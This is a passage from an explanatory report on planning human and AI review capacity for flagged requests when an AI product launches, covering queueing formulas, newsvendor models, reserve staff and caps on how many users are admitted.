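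Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after launch would come from the same mix as the test requests, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. xAI could have used the method to forecast how often existing kinds of request would get a harmful answer, but not to foresee that millions of people would suddenly start making one kind of request. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would at least detect such a change after it began.

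### Abuse can rise without new users

Attackers can also become more productive. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using agentic frameworks, software built for security testing that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction.

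The attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said the frameworks made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no new capability. A safety team that only asked whether its model could do something new would therefore have missed the change. The NCSC didn't publish the number of attacks, so the size of the increase is unknown.

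The rise may also have taken time to become visible. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering many more software weaknesses but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase that had begun in September.

Some attackers run cheap open models on their own computers, so this abuse never reaches a commercial AI company's monitoring systems. Others buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The developer may see one ordinary-looking customer account where there are dozens of attackers, which makes the number of users an even worse guide to the amount of abuse.

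In the running example, suppose 100 accounts connect the assistant to such a framework and each sends 10,000 requests a day. Those accounts are 0.01% of users, but their 1 million requests increase the daily total by a tenth. If the software flags 1% of those requests, the company gets 10,000 extra flags a day and needs 167 reviewers instead of 84.

This kind of abuse may be easier to detect than a few harmful messages from an ordinary user. The NCSC noted that the frameworks leave plenty of traces for defenders, though it warned that future versions could be stealthier. An AI company could look for similar traces by tracking requests and flags per account, since totals across all users would hide 100 very busy accounts among a million normal ones.

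## How many reviewers does a given volume of flags need?

The running example's 84 reviewers have just enough hours in the day for 10,000 flags, but flags arrive unevenly. Reviewers can't save idle time from quiet minutes for busy ones, so a team whose hours exactly match the work has long queues. The extra staff needed to cover this random bunching is easy to calculate and fairly small, but covering a wrong forecast takes far more people.

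### The chance that a flag has to wait

A review team works much like a call centre, with flags in place of calls. Its offered load, R, is the average number of reviewers busy at any moment, which is 20.8 in the example. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes four people who each work six productive hours a day, so a team of 84 keeps an average of 21 on duty.

The Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang published the standard formula for the chance of waiting in 1917. With n reviewers on duty, and n larger than R, the version that Zan, Hasenbein and Morton (2013) give in *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* is equivalent to:

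**chance of waiting = A ÷ (S + A)**

**A = (Rⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − R)**

**S = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!**

S covers the cases in which at least one reviewer is free, and A covers the cases in which all n are busy. The formula, known as Erlang C, assumes that flags arrive independently and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The table applies the formula to the example.

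| Reviewers on duty | Reviewers at work each day | Flags that have to wait | Average wait for those flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 84 | 96% | 18 minutes |
| 22 | 88 | 73% | 2.6 minutes |
| 26 | 104 | 20% | 35 seconds |
| 30 | 120 | 4% | 20 seconds |

Having four more people at work each day cuts the average wait from 18 minutes to under 3. An 18-minute wait is acceptable for most flags but may not be for a threat to someone's life, so the company can put urgent flags first. If 5% of flags are urgent and the software recognises them, 21 reviewers on duty could start on them after an average of about nine seconds. The other flags would wait less than a minute longer.

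A simpler formula gives almost the same staffing numbers. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) derive it in *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* by imagining an unlimited number of reviewers, so that no flag ever waits. The number of busy reviewers then varies randomly around R, with a standard deviation of √R. The team should therefore be larger than R by some multiple, b, of that standard deviation:

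**n = R + b√R**

With b = 1, the example needs 20.8 + 4.6 = 25.4 reviewers, rounded up to 26, and in a large team about 22% of flags have to wait. Green and colleagues suggest b = 2 as a rule of thumb for avoiding congestion. With b = 2, the example needs 30 reviewers, and about 3% of flags have to wait.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. At a miss ratio of 50, R is 1,042 and the rule with b = 1 gives 1,074 reviewers, a margin of 3% of the load, compared with 25% at the planned volume. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare this rule with two alternatives. One adds the same number of people at every size, but five extra reviewers would leave about 80% of flags waiting at the larger volume. The other adds a fixed percentage, and a 25% margin at that volume would leave about 260 people idle at any moment.

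These economies disappear when reviewers can't share the work. If the example's flags came in ten languages in equal numbers and each reviewer read only one, each language would have an R of 2.1 and need four reviewers on duty. The company would then need 40 reviewers on duty instead of 26 to keep the same chance that a flag has to wait.

These numbers are too low for two reasons. The number of flags varies through the day, so Green and colleagues recommend calculating the staff for each short period separately and warn against staffing for the day's average. If the busiest hour brought twice the average number of flags and the quietest brought half, the example would need 49 people on duty in the busiest hour and 14 in the quietest. Review times can also vary more than the formula assumes. Green and colleagues consider the formula reasonable as long as the variance of review times is no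 more than about twice the square of their average. If nine flags in ten take 1 minute and the tenth takes 21, the variance is four times the square of the average. Under a common approximation, the average wait is then about two and a half times as long as the wait calculated with the formula.

### When the arrival rate is itself a guess

This assumes that the company knows how many flags to expect on average. In the example, it needs about five extra people on duty because flags arrive at random. If twice as many people use the product as forecast, the company needs another 21 on duty, and if 50 times as many do, it needs over a thousand.

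A planner can include the uncertainty of the forecast in the margin. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, describe a model in which the true arrival rate is the forecast multiplied by a random factor. If s is the standard deviation of that factor, the staffing rule becomes:

**n = R + b√(R + s²R²)**

The first term under the root comes from random arrivals and the second from the uncertain forecast. The second grows with the square of R, so it soon becomes much larger than the first, and the margin becomes a nearly constant percentage of the load. In Kahn's survey, the average forecast error for new-to-the-world products was about 60%. Using 0.6 for s gives 35 reviewers on duty in the example, and ignoring random arrivals would lower that only to 34.

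Even an established service has more variation than the square-root rule assumes. Hong and colleagues studied calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. They found that the variance of the number of calls in a ten-minute period grew roughly as the average to the power of 1.21, whereas purely random arrivals would give a power of 1. Their rule therefore adds b × R^0.605 instead of b√R. In the table, b is 1 throughout, and the second row assumes that flags vary as those calls did.

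| Source of uncertainty | Reviewers on duty, R = 20.8 | Reviewers on duty, R = 1,042 |
|---|---|---|
| Random arrivals only | 26 | 1,074 |
| Variation like New York's 311 line | 28 | 1,109 |
| Forecast uncertain by 60% | 35 | 1,668 |

Even a 60% margin does not protect against a miss ratio of 5 or 50. The rule works best when errors roughly follow a bell curve, but uptake errors have a long tail, with rare misses that are enormous.

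*Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) examines how well a company would do if it ignored random variation in arrivals and weighed only the cost of an unneeded worker against the cost of unserved demand, as a newsagent does when ordering papers before knowing how many will sell. Koçağa, Armony and Ward report in *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) that this method performs extremely well when uncertainty about the arrival rate is larger than the random variation. That is normally the case before a launch, so a company should estimate the range of possible uptake before refining its queueing model.

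Koçağa and colleagues studied a call centre that can send some calls to an outside vendor for a fee per call. The centre sets its staffing before it knows the arrival rate, then decides call by call what to send out. They propose staffing by a square-root rule and sending calls to the vendor whenever the queue passes a set length. In their numerical tests, this policy worked well even when the arrival rate was far more uncertain than their proof allows. But they assume the vendor always has enough capacity, which is doubtful if an AI company suddenly needs 4,000 reviewers who know its rules.

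### How long a backlog lasts

Erlang's formula stops working when flags arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, because the queue then grows for as long as the overload lasts. The calculation becomes a subtraction. Suppose 50,000 flags a day arrive for a week at the company in the example, which can decide 10,000. The backlog reaches 280,000. If arrivals then fall back to 10,000 and the company doubles its capacity to 20,000:

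**days to clear = backlog ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals) = 280,000 ÷ 10,000 = 28**

One week of high demand causes five weeks of delays. If reviewers work through flags in order, a flag that arrives at the end of the surge waits 14 days. If arrivals settle at 15,000 a day after the surge, clearing the backlog takes 56 days, and if capacity stays at 10,000 a day, the backlog never shrinks. A call centre recovers faster because callers hang up, whereas flags stay in the queue until someone decides them or the company discards them.

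Doubling capacity means finding 84 more reviewers, and every day of delay adds a day to the recovery. Facebook's hiring gives an idea of the pace. In 2017, after people used its live video service to broadcast murders and suicides, Mark Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 reviewers to the existing 4,500 over the next year, according to Fortune's *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017). Facebook had 7,500 reviewers by July 2018, so it seems to have kept the promise within about 14 months.

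Facebook's plan to add 3,000 reviewers in a year meant hiring about 250 people a month, or growth of two thirds. The same growth would take the example's team from 84 to 140, enough for a miss ratio of about 1.7. Even much faster hiring would come too late for a surge that lasts a week. Facebook may also have needed some of the new staff for extra work. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg Says Facebook Will Add 3,000 People to Review Content* reports that Zuckerberg also planned to make it easier for users to report problems, which would normally increase the number of flags.

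### Choosing how much to flag

A company can change the number of flags within minutes by adjusting how suspicious a request must look before the software flags it. Suppose 1,000 of the example's 10 million daily requests (0.01%) are harmful. The table compares two settings. The sensitive one flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, while the strict one flags 80% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones.

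| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Total flags | about 10,900 | about 5,800 |
| Precision | 8% | 14% |
| Reviewers at work each day | 91 | 49 |

The strict setting needs 42 fewer reviewers but misses twice as many harmful requests. The sensitive setting requires about two and a half hours of extra review for each additional harmful request it catches. That may be a good use of time if the request is about a planned attack but not if it is spam, so a company should set the threshold separately for each kind of harm.

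A team that can't keep up with its flags can catch more harm by flagging less. At a miss ratio of 5, the sensitive setting produces about 54,500 flags a day, and 84 reviewers can decide only about 10,000 of them. At 8% precision, they find about 830 harmful requests a day if they take flags in order of arrival. With the strict setting, the same reviewers find about 1,390 because they spend less time on harmless requests. The team can get a similar benefit without discarding anything if the software ranks flags by how suspicious they look and reviewers start with the most suspicious.

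The number of reviewers the strict setting saves also depends on how long each kind of flag takes to review. If a harmless flag takes 2 minutes and a harmful one takes 10, the sensitive setting needs 81 reviewers and the strict one needs 50. The strict setting then saves 31 reviewers instead of 42, because most of the flags it removes are harmless ones that are quick to review.

### Three approaches to running a review queue

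Facebook found these formulas too simple for its queues. Makhijani and colleagues explain that arrivals and review speeds changed over time, capacity didn't always match demand, and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone reviewed it. Their simulator, QUEST, instead replays past flags one by one, using the reviewers' actual schedules, languages and skills. Flags can move between queues or return for a second review, as they do in reality. Planners can change the number of reviewers, for example, and compare the results.

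In one example, the planners considered giving a team in Texas an additional queue. The change raised the team's work by only 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653 of the 1,660 available. But the share of time reviewers were busy rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to decide a flag rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. Erlang's formula predicts the same kind of jump when a team loses its last few spare hours.

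QUEST also helped Facebook choose the order of review. When capacity was short, giving the most important group of flags absolute priority prevented the most harm. With more reviewers, reserving 40% of assignments for a less important group worked better, because reviewers also got to more of the other valuable flags. A company that sets its priorities during a shortage should therefore reconsider them once new staff arrive.

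A simulator of this kind needs a history of flags, which a new product doesn't have. Planners can simulate higher demand by resampling old flags, but the mix of flags stays roughly the same. QUEST could simulate every kind of flag becoming five times as common, but it could not predict a new kind of abuse like the one that followed Grok's image-editing launch.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked on the decision about which posts people should see at all. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or 4 million posts each. At the running example's pace of 120 decisions a day, a reviewer could check about one in 1,600. Platforms typically send a post to a person when the software's estimate of its harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the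 reviewers are, and propose a rule that compares two quantities:

**send to review if w × r × L > number of similar posts already waiting**

Here r is the expected harm per hour if the software makes the decision alone, L is how long people will keep seeing the post, and w is a weight the platform chooses. A post that scores 200 goes to a reviewer when 50 similar posts are waiting, but the software decides it when 5,000 are waiting. The effective threshold therefore rises automatically during a surge and falls afterwards.

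They proved that if software makes every decision, or people review everything, the average loss grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time, and no deterministic rule can improve on square-root growth. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the loss grows about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The rule also did better in their simulations. They assumed that reviewers always judge correctly, which favours sending posts to people. With a chat assistant, the user reads a harmful answer immediately, so reviewing the flag can only prevent the account's next harmful request. L would then be the time the account is likely to stay active.

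Lee and colleagues took the number of flags as given and asked which one a reviewer should open next. A standard rule picks the flag for which delay does the most harm relative to its review time, but the software may have mislabelled the flag. Suppose the harm from an hour's delay is 100 for a real threat, 20 for a real fraud and 1 for a false alarm. If 8% of the flags labelled as threats are real and the rest are false alarms, the expected harm from delaying one is 8.9. If 60% of the fraud flags are real, the expected harm is 12.4, so a reviewer should open the fraud flag first if both have waited equally long and take the same time to review. Lee and colleagues proved that a rule based on these expected harms is the best possible when reviewers are almost fully busy.

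The corrected rule was tested in a simulation with real online comments, sorted by whether they were toxic and which of five groups of people they mentioned. Each rule was compared with a scheduler that knew every comment's true type. The corrected rule's shortfall was about 30% smaller than that of the rule that trusted the labels, and 60–70% smaller than that of an AI system trained to schedule by trial and error. The trial-and-error method was also unreliable, with a cost that ranged from about 10 at the tenth percentile to 60 at the ninetieth across 672 sets of training options.

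The same work includes a method for choosing the filter threshold and the number of reviewers together, by adding up the costs of harmful posts the filter misses, wrong decisions, salaries and delay. Choosing a threshold by precision alone gave the right answer only when one of the costs, such as salaries, was much larger than the others. A company preparing a launch could make the same calculation for several levels of uptake, since the best threshold for 1 million users may be poor for 5 million.

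### AI models as reviewers

AI models now make many of the decisions that reviewers used to make, probably including many of Anthropic's account bans. In the first half of 2026, users won 42,000 appeals, equal to 0.37% of all bans, up from 0.12% in the previous half-year. The share of mistaken bans must be higher, because most banned users never appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 11%, there would be 1.2 million mistakes. People banned by mistake are more likely to appeal, so the real number is probably well below that, but the range from 42,000 to 1.2 million is almost thirtyfold. Appeals also provide no information about harmful accounts that the software left open.

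An AI reviewer's speed is less in doubt than its accuracy. The New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 Grok images, a job that would have taken one person about 730 working days at 30 seconds an image. But a more accurate model wouldn't have settled the newspaper's disagreement with the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which was mostly about what to count.

Average accuracy can also hide serious weaknesses. One of Lee and colleagues' classifiers was right 88% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on its worst type of comment. These models were small and far weaker than the ones AI companies now use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance. Still, a company that checks only the average could miss a language or a kind of harm that its AI reviewer handles badly.

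Even an imperfect AI reviewer could save a lot of work. Suppose one reads all 10,900 flags from the sensitive setting, along with the surrounding conversations, and correctly judges 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones. It passes 855 harmful and about 500 harmless requests on for human review, which then takes 12 people instead of 91. It also dismisses 45 harmful requests, which raises the daily number of missed cases from 100 to 145.

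The 95% assumption may be optimistic for harmless flags, because the first system wrongly flagged these requests and a second model with similar training may make the same mistakes. If the AI reviewer recognised only 60% of them as harmless, about 4,850 flags would remain and the company would need 41 reviewers.

People also have to check what the AI reviewer dismisses. Lykouris and Weng point out that software learns only from the cases people review, so it can keep repeating a mistake in cases nobody sees. They therefore reserve some human reviews for posts chosen mainly because the software can learn from them.

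In the example, the AI reviewer dismisses about 9,500 flags a day, of which 45 are harmful. Checking a random 1,000 of them takes 50 hours, or nine human reviewers, and would find about five harmful requests. From one day's sample, the company could conclude only that the AI reviewer dismisses between 15 and 110 harmful requests a day. After a week of daily samples, the range would narrow to about 30 to 65.

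The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of users, because its precision depends almost entirely on its own size. At a miss ratio of 50, the company would need about 565 reviewers for the flags that the AI reviewer passes on and nine for the sample, compared with more than 4,500 without the AI reviewer. The original 84 reviewers could handle a miss ratio of about 6. But the number of mistakes does grow with the number of users, and at a miss ratio of 50 the AI reviewer would wrongly dismiss 2,250 harmful requests a day.

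## How much capacity should be ready on launch day?

Queueing formulas turn an expected number of flags into a number of reviewers, but before launch the company has only a wide range of possible flag counts. Shops have the same problem when they order stock before they know demand, and their standard tool is the newsvendor model.

### The newsvendor model

Let Cu be the cost of each unit of capacity the company turns out to lack, and Co the cost of each unit it turns out not to need. One more reviewer is worth having as long as the chance of needing that person, times Cu, is larger than the chance of not needing them, times Co. The two sides are equal when the chance that capacity covers demand is:

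**Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)**

If a missing reviewer costs nine times as much as an idle one, the company should prepare for the 90th percentile of its demand forecast, a level it expects demand to exceed only one time in ten. If the two costs are equal, it should prepare for the median forecast.

The model needs a forecast with probabilities attached. Suppose the company in the running example gives 1 million daily users as its median and is 90% sure that the number will fall between 200,000 and 5 million. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for ratios, fits this range, and the capacity to prepare is:

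**capacity = median × e^(0.98z)**

Here z is 1.28 for a 90% chance of having enough reviewers and 2.33 for a 99% chance. A 9:1 cost ratio gives 3.5 times the median, or about 290 reviewers working each day. A 99:1 ratio gives 9.7 times the median, or about 810.

### Putting a price on an unread flag

The cost ratio matters a great deal, and nobody can look it up. Suppose a reviewer costs $200 a day and reviews 120 flags a day, of which 8% are harmful. Each missing reviewer then leaves about ten harmful requests unread a day. A 9:1 ratio implies that reading those 120 flags is worth $2,000, or about $200 per harmful request. A 99:1 ratio implies about $2,000 per harmful request. Either amount is probably too high for spam and far too low for a credible threat to someone's life, so the company should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

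Delay also matters more for some harms than for others. Reviewing a spam account a week late does little damage, but a late review can't undo an attack or recover money a fraudster has already moved. If reviewers start with the most dangerous flags, a small shortage leaves only the least worrying ones unread. Cu therefore rises as the shortage grows, whereas it is constant in the basic model.

Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. The victim of a fraud may never have used the product, and their loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts. If the company estimates that each missing reviewer costs it three times as much in fines and bad publicity as an idle reviewer would, it will prepare about 160 reviewers. If the full cost to everyone is 99 times that of an idle reviewer, it needs 810.

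Raising the plan from 290 to 810 reviewers adds $104,000 a day, or about $2.9 million over the first four weeks. That money could instead pay engineers to build better safeguards, which probably mattered more than reviewers in the Grok surge. Besides wages, Co should therefore include the value of the best other safety work the company gives up. Co also grows with the length of the commitment. American television makers, for example, still had idle factories two years after colour sales peaked. Reviewers with no flags to read are less of a waste if they sample unflagged requests or check what an AI reviewer dismissed.

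### Thin and heavy tails

The lognormal forecast gives a 50-fold surprise a chance of about 1 in 30,000. Surprises of that size have happened, including with Pokémon GO, whose traffic was ten times even its worst-case plan. The forecast's tail is therefore too thin, meaning it assigns too little probability to extreme outcomes.

Sales data often have heavier tails. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) reviews research on demand for books, films and car parts, among other products. One of the studies estimated book sales from Amazon's sales rankings and found that a power law with an exponent of about 1.2 described them reasonably well. Under such a law, sales ten times as high are only about 16 times as rare.

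If the company keeps its lognormal forecast for the lowest 90% of outcomes and uses this power law for the rest, the chance of a 50-fold surprise rises to about 1 in 240. That estimate is probably too high, because the exponent describes how sales differ between books, and a decent forecast should predict some of those differences. With an exponent of 2, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

Herbert Scarf, an American economist, published another approach in 1958. His rule uses only the mean and standard deviation of demand and chooses the capacity that does best under the worst distribution with those values. With f for Cu ÷ (Cu + Co), the rule is:

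**capacity = mean + ½ × standard deviation × (2f − 1) ÷ √(f(1 − f))**

In the running example, the lognormal forecast has a mean of 1.6 million users and a standard deviation of 2.0 million. The table compares the approaches.

| Cost ratio | Lognormal forecast | Power-law tail, exponent 2 | Power-law tail, exponent 1.2 | Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 230 |
| 9:1 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 360 |
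| 99:1 | 810 | 920 | 1,990 | 970 |

The tail doesn't change the plan in the first two rows because the forecasts differ only in the top 10% of outcomes. At 99:1, the tail more than doubles the planned capacity. A company that takes rare harms seriously therefore has to think harder about extreme uptake.

Critics call Scarf's rule too conservative because its worst case is an artificial distribution with only two possible levels of demand. Das and colleagues answer that the rule's quantities are also the best ones for a realistic distribution with a heavy tail and infinite variance. When they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution, their extended version of the rule did better than the quantity calculated for the ordinary distribution alone. But the rule can also be too cautious about hiring. In the example, it gives zero reviewers if the cost ratio is below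 about 1.6:1, because the worst case then includes a large chance that nobody uses the product.

A heavier tail in demand doesn't always call for more capacity. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) examines a case where average demand is fixed and a shortage is ten times as costly as a surplus. As the tail gets heavier, the best quantity to stock first rises and then falls back to the average. This may be because, with a very heavy tail, most of the average comes from enormous but extremely rare demand, which no sensible amount of stock would cover.

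### Using past misses to set the range

A company can take the range from the results of similar past projects instead of choosing a distribution by its mathematical shape. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this approach, called reference class forecasting, from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains how the forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In practice, this means moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range to match the class.

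Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a school curriculum that Kahneman helped to write. Team members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team ignored this information and finished eight years later.

The method can also be applied to demand forecasts. Passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51.4% below forecast, and 84% of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. If AI launches fell short by the same average, the company in the running example would lower its median from 84 reviewers to 41. If it compared its product with viral apps instead, it would raise the median many times over. The result depends on which class the planner thinks the product belongs to.

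Supporters of the method acknowledge this difficulty. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as both an art and a science, and finding good data as the hardest part. Goodwin writes in *Making the best use of management judgment in new product forecasting* that a wide class includes products that have little in common with the new one, while a few unusual sales histories can have too much influence in a narrow class. Flyvbjerg adds that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes.

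For a plan with a 99:1 cost ratio, the most important judgement is whether 50-fold surprises happen more than once in 100 launches. Suppose two of 100 past launches had a miss ratio of 50 and the rest had ratios of 5 or less. The 99% point is then 50, and the newsvendor model gives 4,167 reviewers. If a different choice of launches makes the frequency one in 200, the model gives 417 at most. The model alone can't determine which frequency is right, which is a good reason to hold most of the extra capacity in a cheaper form than permanent staff.

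### Three kinds of reserve capacity

Reserve capacity is capacity that the company arranges in advance but uses only if demand exceeds the plan. An outside review firm might charge $20 a day to keep a trained reviewer on standby and $300 for each day of work. A permanent reviewer at $200 a day is then cheaper only if the chance of needing that person is above 60%:

**(200 − 20) ÷ 300 = 0.6**

With the lognormal forecast and the 9:1 ratio, the company should employ 65 permanent reviewers and keep about 700 on standby. This would cover about nine times the forecast and cost about $50,000 a day on average. A team of 290 permanent reviewers would cover 3.5 times the forecast and cost $58,000 a day. The prices are invented, but a low standby fee is an advantage in general.

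The calculation assumes that the firm can supply 700 suitable people. A firm that sells the same standby reviewers to several AI companies can serve them all only if their surges come at different times. A major news event or a new kind of abuse could affect all of those companies at once. A company should ask how many other clients share the reserve, and test the reserve before launch by sending the reviewers real flags.

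Cross-trained staff, such as support agents or engineers who have learned to review flags, are available sooner but in smaller numbers. If 100 of them each review for six hours a day, they can decide 12,000 flags a day, more than the example's regular team of 84. But a surge in uptake also adds work to their normal jobs, so they can probably help for only a few days. They are most useful for urgent flags while outside reviewers are starting.

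Britain has begun to make this kind of planning part of its online safety rules. *Crisis response protocol* (2026), a statement from the communications regulator Ofcom, recommends that companies prepare a temporary response team from several departments, because usual moderation may not be enough in a crisis. Ofcom warns that companies without a plan may lose time recognising the crisis and finding people to deal with it. According to *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, the measure covers services with a high risk of harms such as terrorism or hate, and large services with a medium risk. It applies to services where users share content with each other, so it wouldn't cover every chat assistant, and it still had to go through Parliament when Ofcom published it in June.

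Stricter automatic blocking is the reserve capacity that can be deployed fastest, and two large platforms, including YouTube, have tried it. When the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers in 2020, the company chose to remove too much content rather than too little, according to its post *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. It took down 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

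Appeals to YouTube rose from 166,000 to 325,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter, so the share of successful appeals roughly doubled, from about a quarter to a half. Appeals also need reviewers, so blocking only postpones some of the review work.

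Meta, Facebook's owner, made a similar choice after the attacks on Israel on 7 October 2023. It lowered the confidence its software needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that this reduced the risk of missing harmful posts but led to more wrongful removals. In one case, Meta's software removed a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Meta had described the change as temporary but hadn't restored the earlier settings by 11 December, according to PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. A company that plans to use stricter blocking should set an end date in advance and keep some reviewers for appeals.

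Blocking may do less damage in a chat assistant than on a video site. At a miss ratio of 5, the example's sensitive setting wrongly flags about 50,000 of 50 million daily requests. If the assistant refused all of them, one harmless request in a thousand would fail, and the user could rephrase it. Closing 50,000 innocent accounts a day would be much worse. Refusal doesn't stop someone who is planning violence from looking for help elsewhere, so flags about threats still need human review.

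### Revising the plan from early demand

A company can commit to part of its capacity before launch and decide on the rest when it sees demand. A well-known test of this approach was at Sport Obermeyer, a maker of ski clothes that had to start production long before shops placed their orders. *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty Through Accurate Response to Early Sales* (Fisher and Raman, 1996) models production as two decisions. The firm makes a first batch of each product, observes early orders, and calculates a new newsvendor quantity from the updated forecast. It then produces the difference, unless the first batch already exceeds that quantity.

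According to Li's presentation *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, which summarises the paper, Sport Obermeyer committed about 40% of production in November, ten months before the selling season. Several people forecast each product's sales separately, and the more their forecasts differed, the less accurate the forecast tended to be. Very large errors were also more common than a bell curve would predict. An AI company could compare separate forecasts in the same way before launch, although the betting pool at OpenAI shows that everyone's guess can be too low.

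Fisher and Raman estimated that their method cut costs enough to raise profits by 60% compared with the firm's existing, informal way of responding to early orders. It roughly quadrupled profits compared with committing to everything in advance. Much of that gain therefore came from simply waiting for information, so a planner could get some of the benefit without a sophisticated model.

For a software launch, the closest equivalent to early orders is the number of sign-ups each hour compared with an hourly forecast. Suppose experience shows that the first day's sign-ups predict uptake to within a factor of two, nine times out of ten. Combining this signal with the lognormal forecast gives:

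**new estimate = forecast^0.16 × signal^0.84**

The signal gets most of the weight because it is much more precise than the forecast.

| Uptake suggested by the first day | New estimate | Reviewers at 9:1 | Reviewers at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 1 million | 290 | 810 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 140 | 210 |
| 5 million | 3.9 million | 530 | 800 |
| 50 million | 27 million | 3,700 | 5,600 |

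If the first day matches the forecast, the company can release about three quarters of its capacity under the 99:1 plan. In the last row, the data suggest 50 million users, but the formula gives only 27 million because the original thin-tailed forecast treated 50 million as nearly impossible. The people who ran Pokémon GO's launch made the same mistake when they doubted their own traffic figures. With a heavy-tailed forecast, the new estimate would be much closer to 50 million.

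Sign-ups are an incomplete signal. Use of Threads halved within a week, so a first-day figure can justify calling in standby reviewers but not hiring permanent ones. The Grok surge involved far more requests per user, which sign-up counts would not have shown. The company should also track requests per user and flags per request, separately for each language. The law firm Wiggin lists a rise in complaints or flagged content among the warning signs that companies could use under Ofcom's measure.

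A company can save time by agreeing on its response in advance, for example to call in the outside firm if sign-ups in the first six hours exceed three times the plan. Otherwise managers may spend the first day arguing about whether the numbers are real, and at a miss ratio of 5, each day of delay adds 40,000 flags to the backlog. The company can also slow the backlog's growth by limiting access to the product.

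## Can a company hold uptake to what it can monitor?

A company that runs an AI product on its own servers can control how many people use it, so it can keep uptake close to what its reviewers can handle. It has less control over harm, because a few users can cause much of it. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control uptake or harm.

### How many users a team can cover

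Turned round, the load formula gives the number of users that a fixed team can cover:

**users admitted = review hours available ÷ (requests per user × flag rate × review time)**

In the running example, 84 reviewers have 504 productive hours a day, so they can cover just over 1 million daily users. This cap on users changes when any of the other inputs changes.

| Change | Daily users that 84 reviewers can cover |
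|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million |
| Flag rate falls to 0.05% | 2.0 million |
| Flag rate rises to 0.2% | 504,000 |
| Review time rises to 5 minutes | 605,000 |
| Requests per user rise 14-fold, as Grok's images did | 72,000 |

The company should therefore recalculate the cap from live data instead of fixing it at launch. It should also leave some slack, because a cap of 1 million would keep every reviewer fully busy. If only about a fifth of flags may wait for a reviewer, the square-root staffing rule lowers the cap to about 810,000. Each language also needs its own cap. If 2 of the 84 reviewers read Portuguese, the company can admit about 24,000 Portuguese speakers.

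Companies have used several instruments to limit access, and their declared reason was often something other than safety.

| Instrument | What it mainly limits | Case | Declared reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Users | DALL-E 2, 2022 | Safety |
| Invitation codes | Growth in users | Sora 2, 2025 | Safety, and joining with friends |
| Opening by country | Users and languages | Sora 2, 2025 | None given |
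| Closed sign-ups | New users | DeepSeek, 2025 | Cyberattacks |
| Usage caps | Requests per user | ChatGPT images, 2025 | Computing power |
| Paid-only access | Users and requests | First Sora product, 2024 | None given directly |
| Holding back features | Flag rate | DALL-E 2 and Sora 2 | Safety |
| Vetted access | Who can make risky requests | Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Safety |

### Limiting the number of users

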